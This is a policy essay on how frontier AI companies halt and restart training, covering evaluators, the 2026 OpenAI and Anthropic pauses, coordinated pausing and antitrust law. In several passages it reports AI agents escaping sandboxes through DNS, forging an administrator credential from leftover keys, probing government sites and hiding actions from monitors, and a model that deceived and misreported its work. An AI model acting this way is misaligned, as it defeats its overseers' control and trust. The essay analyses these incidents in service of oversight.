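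Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three say that the firings have had a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees may not know what would get them fired. A company that introduces stop-work authority should give written reasons for dismissing anyone who has used it, and let an outsider review those reasons.

### The unilateralist's curse

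Suppose five organisations could each carry out the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one proceeds and causes the harm.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The problem can arise even when everyone is careful and means well. They suggest, among other remedies, that the organisations share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.

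Organisations that can't talk to each other can still learn from each other's restraint. Suppose half of all such projects are harmful, and each of five organisations independently judges both harmful and safe projects correctly 90% of the time. If one organisation judges a project safe without knowing the others' views, there is a 10% chance that the project is harmful. If it knows that the other four have all examined the project and turned it down, the odds are 729 to 1 that the project is harmful.

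The organisations can also agree to defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote. Three of the five would then have to make the same mistake for a harmful project to go ahead, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

Deferring to others can also block good work. If a project is beneficial, and each of five organisations has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, a rule that all must agree will block it 41% of the time. A majority vote reduces this to less than 1%, but only if the errors are independent. Companies that use similar tests may all miss the same danger or share an unfounded fear, and a lone dissenter may be the only one with the right evidence. It makes sense for a dissenter to defer more readily to people who have seen its evidence and still disagree.

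A company may still halt its own work even if its rivals carry on. The unilateralist's curse arises when one organisation can impose a result on everyone, but a company that halts its own work leaves the others free to continue.

A company can also use this arithmetic to its advantage by requiring two approvals for a risky run. If the head of safety and an outside board each wrongly approve 10% of harmful runs, and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. But a board that relies on the head of safety's summary will tend to repeat the same mistakes, so it needs its own access to the evidence.

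### How far embedded evaluators have got

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its models and training. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, the two companies had announced these arrangements with embedded evaluators:

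| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests of models and their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
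| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, and no publishing about models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

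Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may question a redaction publicly.

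Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat, and can talk only to certain people. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for a halting condition, because evaluators cannot report that managers ignored a trigger if they cannot find out whether it has fired.

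The companies have good reasons for some limits on outsiders' access, since outsiders might leak trade secrets or have them stolen. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

Neither company has announced that any evaluator can stop work. An evaluator's main power is to publish. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report cited a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's managers were free to decide how to respond. A halting condition could instead have required them to suspend the automated research until METR accepted a better argument.

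Employees might be less open with an evaluator who could shut down their project. A company could therefore have its evaluators decide only whether a trigger has fired, and require the head of safety to order the halt if they say it has.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and a separate internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.

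The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor. The committee's task is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

This committee is the closest the Accord comes to having a decision-maker for a halt. Its members could stop a training run to remedy a problem, but they could also just write a memo, because the signatories did not name any trigger for a halt. The directors are meant to be independent, but they owe duties to the company and may own its shares, unlike the members of a trial's monitoring board.

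The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. The Accord is also voluntary. Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that took it seriously could add the missing rule itself: if the auditor reports that a control has failed, training that depends on that control stops until the committee votes to resume.

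### Whether companies can pace themselves

Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they cannot. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Without such pressure, he expects the companies to capture their evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, while one who earns as much will depend on money from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company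 collapsed in 2001.

The companies' leaders accept part of this. In January, Amodei called AI companies themselves a tier of risk and said their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", as Mowshowitz reports, and proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. He also promised, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

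METR does not yet fit Karpf's prediction of capture. It had criticised Anthropic publicly before he made the prediction, and has since gained the right to publish without a veto. It also raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

Accenture fits much better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

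Karpf's strongest point is about authority. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic could address this by signing a contract that it cannot end for two years, with a penalty for withholding evidence.

### What a halt would cost the people who order it

Karpf also writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. At the offer price, the founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If news of a halt cut the price by a tenth, the founders would lose about $15 billion on paper.

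Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the listing also made thousands of employees millionaires. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A halt during that period would reduce the value of shares that staff can't yet sell, which could make a revolt like the one at OpenAI more likely.

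Anthropic also has bills to pay whether or not it halts. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received about $79 billion from its listing. Customers would also keep paying for existing models if the company stopped only training. Anthropic can therefore afford a halt of several months, which supports Amodei's claim that the listing left it in a stronger position to do the right thing. But most of the people who could order the halt would lose money by doing so.

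Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology poses "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Shareholders who have read this would have little basis for saying that a halt surprised them. However, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told them in the filing that it will not slow down alone. Yet by the end of November, the company had delayed a pretraining run on its own.

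OpenAI's conduct also suggests that companies don't always put money ahead of safety. It had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman has signalled the company won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Both companies have accepted some cost for safety, but each decided for itself when and how much.

In a 2024 letter quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that bespoke corporate governance could not change this.

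Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that by October 2026 nearly 1,400 people had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The rest may disagree, fear for their jobs, or not sign petitions, so the petition is evidence that the worry is common among insiders, but not that most share it.

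A company can't remove these financial interests, but it can ensure that the person who has to act when a trigger fires doesn't share them. Heron's makers could pay their head of safety a fixed salary with no shares, appoint that person for a fixed term, and let only the monitoring board end the appointment early. The head of safety could then halt a run without risking their own money or job.

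## Carrying out a halt and deciding when to restart

Suppose Heron answers 23 of the 100 virus questions correctly in the May test. The head of safety then has a day to stop all training of Heron and its variants. Giving the order takes a minute, but by now the company's machines hold dozens of copies of Heron, and half the engineers use one to write code. The head of safety spends the rest of the day finding out what has to stop and making sure that it has.

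### Stopping the work

The rule sets the minimum scope of the halt, but the cause may affect more than Heron. If a faulty filter let dangerous biology papers into the training data, every model that learned from the same data is suspect. It is safer to stop too much at first and then release jobs one at a time, once somebody has checked each one. Managers are tempted to stop only the run that caused the trouble, because that disrupts the least work.

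OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the company immediately paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each job separately. After another escape in September, OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and paused the others later, although the fault lay in network controls that other runs may have shared.

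Once the scope is clear, staff have to stop what is running. They can save a copy of a model in training and end the run. Agents are harder to stop because they may have started programs on other machines or obtained passwords that still work after the agents are shut down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents. Systems use this material to verify identity, and the model used it to create a new administrator credential. Staff should therefore shut down the agents and cancel every credential the agents could have reached.

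In August, OpenAI described a rule for deciding quickly whether to pause. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because the teams have to stop the work if they still disagree after half an hour.

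The rule didn't prevent a slow response on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got onto the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the rule covered this alert, that delay was about five times the limit. Companies can find such faults by raising a false alarm every month on an expendable run and timing how long it takes to stop.

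After the run stops, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) still exist. Deleting them prevents theft, but it also destroys evidence and makes people more reluctant to order the next halt. It is usually better to keep one encrypted copy that only a few people can open. Leaving other copies on ordinary servers is a mistake, because engineers can still run them and thieves can still reach them. A halted model belongs somewhere like the highly restricted computing clusters that, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has set up to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

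The company also has to decide whether to ever restart from the saved copy. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that escaped in September, even though training had correctly penalised the escape. Further training might have removed the behaviour, but it might also have taught the model to hide it.

### What continues during the halt

A halt that stops all work also stops the work that could end the halt. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first, so they could restart before the rest. Monitoring also has to continue during a halt, since any agent that staff have missed is still active. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

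A halt can also exempt so much "safety work" that the original project continues under that name. To prevent this, the head of safety can ask whether each job would make a model more capable if it succeeded, and stop any job that would.

Engineers whose project is halted need other work, or they will look for a new project themselves. Before Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, it had moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Reassigning staff makes good use of the halt and leaves fewer people whose work depends on an early restart.

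The company should tell its staff in writing, within the hour, what has stopped and who has sole authority to lift the halt. Otherwise a team in another office may start a copy of the run without knowing it is forbidden. The company should then warn outsiders who may be in danger. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the US administration it would delay its Astra model.

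The public should hear exactly what has stopped. Most reports of Anthropic's November announcement describe a delay in pretraining its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, which would be a much larger step. A published list of what had stopped and what was continuing would have made clear whether the pause covered releases.

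The head of safety should also write down the reason for a halt the day it happens. Half a page is enough to cover what staff saw, which line of the rule applied, and what must be true before the work restarts. If the company waits a month, people who already want to restart will write the reason to fit whatever repairs they have made. OpenAI's account of its September halt is a good example. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It said the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions, so readers could tell what it had to repair.

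An investigation then has to find the cause, preferably led by someone who did not build the safeguard that failed, and it should keep looking for other faults after finding the first. In September, the agent got out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they found several other ways to do it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that unknown software flaws and badly configured services had let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

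Investigators should also look for warning signs that people missed. According to Axios, OpenAI had seen some of these signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so an inquiry limited to the weekend of the attack would have left them out.

### Judging whether the work can restart

Somebody must now decide whether the company has met the resumption criterion. For Heron, an outside assessor has to confirm that the company can protect the model from theft. After an escape, the company should have to show that it knows the cause and that people who did not design the repair have tried and failed to defeat it.

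A quiet period is poor evidence that a repair works. In Anthropic's past evaluations, a model broke into real systems about once in every 23,500 runs. If a company's repair had done nothing, and it then carried out *n* further runs, the chance of seeing no break-in would be

(1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ

Even if the repair were useless, a company would have a 65% chance of completing 10,000 clean runs. That chance falls to 5% only at about 70,000 runs. Testers who deliberately try to get out will usually find a hole much sooner than a model that comes across it by accident, so OpenAI learned more by attacking its own systems than it would have by waiting.

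The company can also restart in stages. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and study how its models behaved. A small run puts less at risk if the repair fails, but it may not reveal behaviour that appears only in a more capable model. Each stage needs its own test, and the original trigger must stay in force throughout.

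Restarting should require more agreement than halting. At Heron's company, the head of safety, acting alone, can halt training, but restarting it should require approval from both the head of safety and the outside board.

### The halts of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least seven halts of training or release, not counting Anthropic's halt of its cyber evaluations.

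| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | The July attack | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra | Critical hacking ability not ruled out on 6 August | Astra work that lacked the new controls | Different for each job | Moving the job to a secure environment |
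| Anthropic, RL environments | Break-ins found in July | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Repairs after escape tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The planned October release | Indefinite | – |
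| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027, if Anthropic is satisfied |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. In its August posts, OpenAI attributes them only to "we", so an outsider can't tell who gave the order or who could have refused it.

#### OpenAI in July and August

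Axios reported that by 30 July Altman was saying the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company gave the details on 18 August, apparently after the two-week pause had ended. Outsiders therefore could not see the standard for restarting, or object that it was too low, before training resumed.

The largest run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI was writing the standard for restarting it. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The run restarted ten days later. The new requirements were stricter than the old ones, but OpenAI both wrote them and judged whether it had met them.

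The escape on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, suggests that the standard was too low or that OpenAI had not applied it everywhere. In August, the company had described new network controls designed so that a single compromised job or service could not give unauthorised access to the internet, but it had only started to put its stronger requirements in place. The agent needed just one DNS service that could reach the public internet. In OpenAI's defence, a monitor raised the alarm, and the agent seems to have done little with its access except send questions to a public chatbot.

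The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) also questions how quickly OpenAI resumed training and evaluating the same models after only partial repairs. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept full control over safety and security when the company restructured, must answer for how the company handled the incident. If so, the nonprofit's board could be required to approve the next restart in advance.

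The halt to Astra work came closest to following a published rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical capability. The next day, it announced that it was pausing all Astra work that did not yet meet its stronger security controls. Twelve days later, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to secure environments.

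#### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI said publicly that before ending this pause it would have to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. This was a clear improvement on August, although the company did not say how much red-teaming would be enough. In another statement it promised only to resume when "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

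Most of OpenAI's pause may have been shorter than the 11 days it counts. OpenAI stopped the first run on 20 September and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. According to the Associated Press report in AsiaOne, the decision to halt the other work came on 25 September. If that is right, most of the halt lasted about six days.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred internet access and repaired the flaws its agents found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review they carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions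 from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

#### The cancelled release

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

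OpenAI evidently had a bar, and it gave up a product it had planned to put into ChatGPT because the model did not meet it. But outsiders do not know where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. Jain also said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models used inside the company. A model that hides what it has done may be at least as dangerous inside the company, where it can work on its successor.

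#### Anthropic's two halts

After Anthropic disclosed its pause of higher-risk RL environments at the end of August, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

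The pretraining delay is the only one of the seven that was not a response to an incident or test result. It gives Anthropic time before the dangerous work begins, when stopping is easiest. But it has the vaguest condition for ending, because Anthropic only has to be satisfied with its own progress.

#### What the halts cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for the cost of its delays. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said that the September pause had come at a real competitive cost, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic.

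Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, WPXI reports. This is some evidence that a company can slow down for safety without losing value, but it is weak because the essay announcing the delay also contained other news and the market had been volatile.

### Planned and improvised halts

Only the halt of Astra work clearly followed a trigger that the company had already published. The September halt came fairly close. Six days earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI writes a safety case before each frontier RL run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI stopped the run when an assumption in its safety case proved false. It had not published a rule requiring this, but any developer that writes safety cases could adopt one.

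The halts after the Hugging Face attack were improvised, partly because existing policies were not written for such an event. Altman said those policies dealt mainly with deploying finished models and less with what happens during development. It would be unfair to blame a company for stopping when no rule required it, since a needless stop can be reversed.

Improvising the restart is harder to defend, because by then the company has had time to think and everyone who wants the work to resume has had time to argue for it. A developer can prepare by setting a default restart criterion that applies to any halt. For example, Heron's makers could promise to restart halted work only after they have published the cause of the halt, and an outsider has spent a week trying to defeat the repair and confirmed in writing that the attempts failed. None of the seven halts had a public criterion as strict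 as this.

### How a halt can fail without anyone breaking it

A company can follow the exact terms of a halt and still lose most of the halt's benefit. The most common way is probably to keep running smaller experiments. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale internal research during the pretraining delay. Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

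Small experiments that continue during a halt could offset much of the delay. Suppose a company delays a 30-week training run by six weeks, and experiments during that time produce a method that makes training 20% faster. The run will then take only 25 weeks, so the model will be finished one week later than planned instead of six. The safety staff still get six weeks before training begins, but the halt barely delays the more capable model. To prevent this, a halting condition could limit capability experiments to a tenth of the computing power they normally use.

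Work can also move to another team. Heron's engineers might join a product group that happens to need a model good at biology, or a contractor might continue the run abroad. The rule should therefore cover Heron's data and methods as well as its name. An evaluator can check for this kind of move by looking at chip use. If Heron used 10,000 chips and the company's total chip use for training has not fallen, the evaluator should ask what those chips are being used for now.

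Pressure to relax the criterion for restarting grows as the halt goes on. Suppose the assessor finds 20 ways to steal Heron's weights. After a month, the company has blocked 17, and a manager proposes reclassifying the other three as minor. The manager may be right, but the people making that judgement are under pressure to restart because the company's chips have sat idle for a month. The company should therefore be free to tighten a criterion during a halt but never to loosen it. If the criterion is mistaken, the outside board can correct it and publish the reason.

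Finally, a planned restart date can take the place of evidence in deciding when to resume. Once a company has told its staff that training will start in January, they reserve chips and plan their work around it. Restarting then feels like the default, and somebody has to justify extending the halt. Anthropic could guard against this by publishing, before the restart date, which results would make it wait longer. A date is still useful for making sure that someone reviews the halt. On that day, the people responsible should have to sign a statement that the work has met the criterion for restarting, and if they can't, the halt should continue.

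## Halting when rivals continue

Each of the seven halts in 2026 bound only the company that ordered it. A company that halts alone loses part of its lead, and its halt may not lower the total risk if a less careful rival takes over the work. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

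Companies can avoid much of this loss by halting together. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to halt. The table shows how much each values the possible outcomes, counting its profits and its share of the danger.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A continues | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing, whether B halts (5 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted.

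### When a conditional promise works

Now suppose A promises to halt for as long as B does. If B believes this, it can no longer hope for 5, because A will continue if B does. B would get 3 for halting and 1 for continuing, so it halts.

But B has to trust A, because A could gain 2 by carrying on after B has halted. A can make its promise believable by arranging to lose more than 2 if it breaks it, for instance by signing a contract with a large penalty.

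The promise also fails if B would rather race, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks people exaggerate the danger. If B values a race at 4 instead of 1, it will continue no matter what A promises, and only new evidence or a law will change its decision.

Two rivals may each sincerely promise to stop if the other does, yet both can carry on without breaking their word. So somebody has to name a date, or an event such as a failed test, on which both will stop.

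When A has several rivals, the chance of a halt depends heavily on how many of them must join. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing to halt. If A insists on all four, the halt goes ahead 41% of the time. If A will settle for three, that rises to 82%. A halt can be worthwhile even if one company keeps working. In the earlier example of five companies, the world lost 5 when all of them worked and 3 when only one did.

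Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, which made it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic could answer this by limiting the condition to the few rivals close enough to overtake it, and naming them. Several company policies already contain the reverse, an exception that lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival does.

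### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which a failed test at one company leads all of them to halt.

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers.
3. The others pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the danger and work out how to make the model safe.
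5. Work resumes once developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared his scheme with the Future of Life Institute's open letter in a Marketplace interview, *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). Under his scheme, developers stop only if a model fails, the length of the pause is not arbitrary, and there may be many pauses instead of one. The scheme also gives a developer more reason to admit a bad result, since its rivals have to stop too.

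However, false alarms become more disruptive. Heron's monthly test has about a 7% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model. If five companies each ran it on harmless models, at least one false alarm would occur in about 30% of months, and each alarm would stop all five companies. The developer whose model triggered the alarm should therefore stop at once. The others should start no new runs, but wait a few days for a larger test to confirm the result before stopping current ones.

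The scheme could rest on goodwill alone, but Schuett was "not particularly excited" about that option. Developers could sign an agreement with each other, which he thought was probably illegal. They could all hire the same outside auditor, under contracts that require a pause when a model fails. A government could also require them to pause, which he expected to become necessary at some point.

In 2023, Schuett considered the lack of reliable tests the main obstacle. Only a few dozen people could run the existing tests, which didn't cover every capability that worried researchers. He also named competition law, which has since become the obstacle that companies raise. In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

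### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge these agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

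Holland & Knight thinks no safety argument would be likely to save an agreement to slow AI if a court put it in the first group. An agreement in the second group would have a better chance, but the companies would still have to show that it benefits competition. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, which the society said endangered public safety.

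The wording of an agreement may matter as much as its purpose. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a plan to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge says the companies' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He says they could have stressed shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

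David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. He may be right about a narrow safety project, but a general slowdown would be harder to defend as a by-product of one.

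Companies can also break the law by agreeing to be no safer than they have to be. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. A shared AI standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to do more.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued the developers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Amodei. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The published statements seem to be weak evidence of a deal, because the leaders mostly agreed that slowing down would be good and set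 no shared limit. The suit was filed on 18 September and had apparently produced no ruling by December. A promise to stop if a named rival stops would give such plaintiffs stronger evidence, since it invites the rival to agree.

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Smaller developers share his worry that the leading companies want to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

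Officials think existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a possible template, a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, a developer could probably tell its rivals that a model had failed a test, which coordinated pausing requires. An agreement among rivals to pause is much riskier, because it would affect release dates and the pace of innovation, which Mondaq places closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

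Companies that want more certainty have few ways to get it. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. A company can also request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. But guidance and letters cover only the agencies' own actions, so a customer or a state could still sue, although a court might find the agencies' view persuasive.

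Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman had said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to work on giving the public confidence in AI safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, likewise said that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. Neither claim settles whether the companies could lawfully agree to stop.

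If a statute required every developer to stop, the companies would not need to agree to do so. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. Under one, an authority could block the training or deployment of any model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities. This is close to the legally required version of coordinated pausing, though as described it would stop only the models that fail the standard, not related work elsewhere.

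### Checking that everyone has stopped

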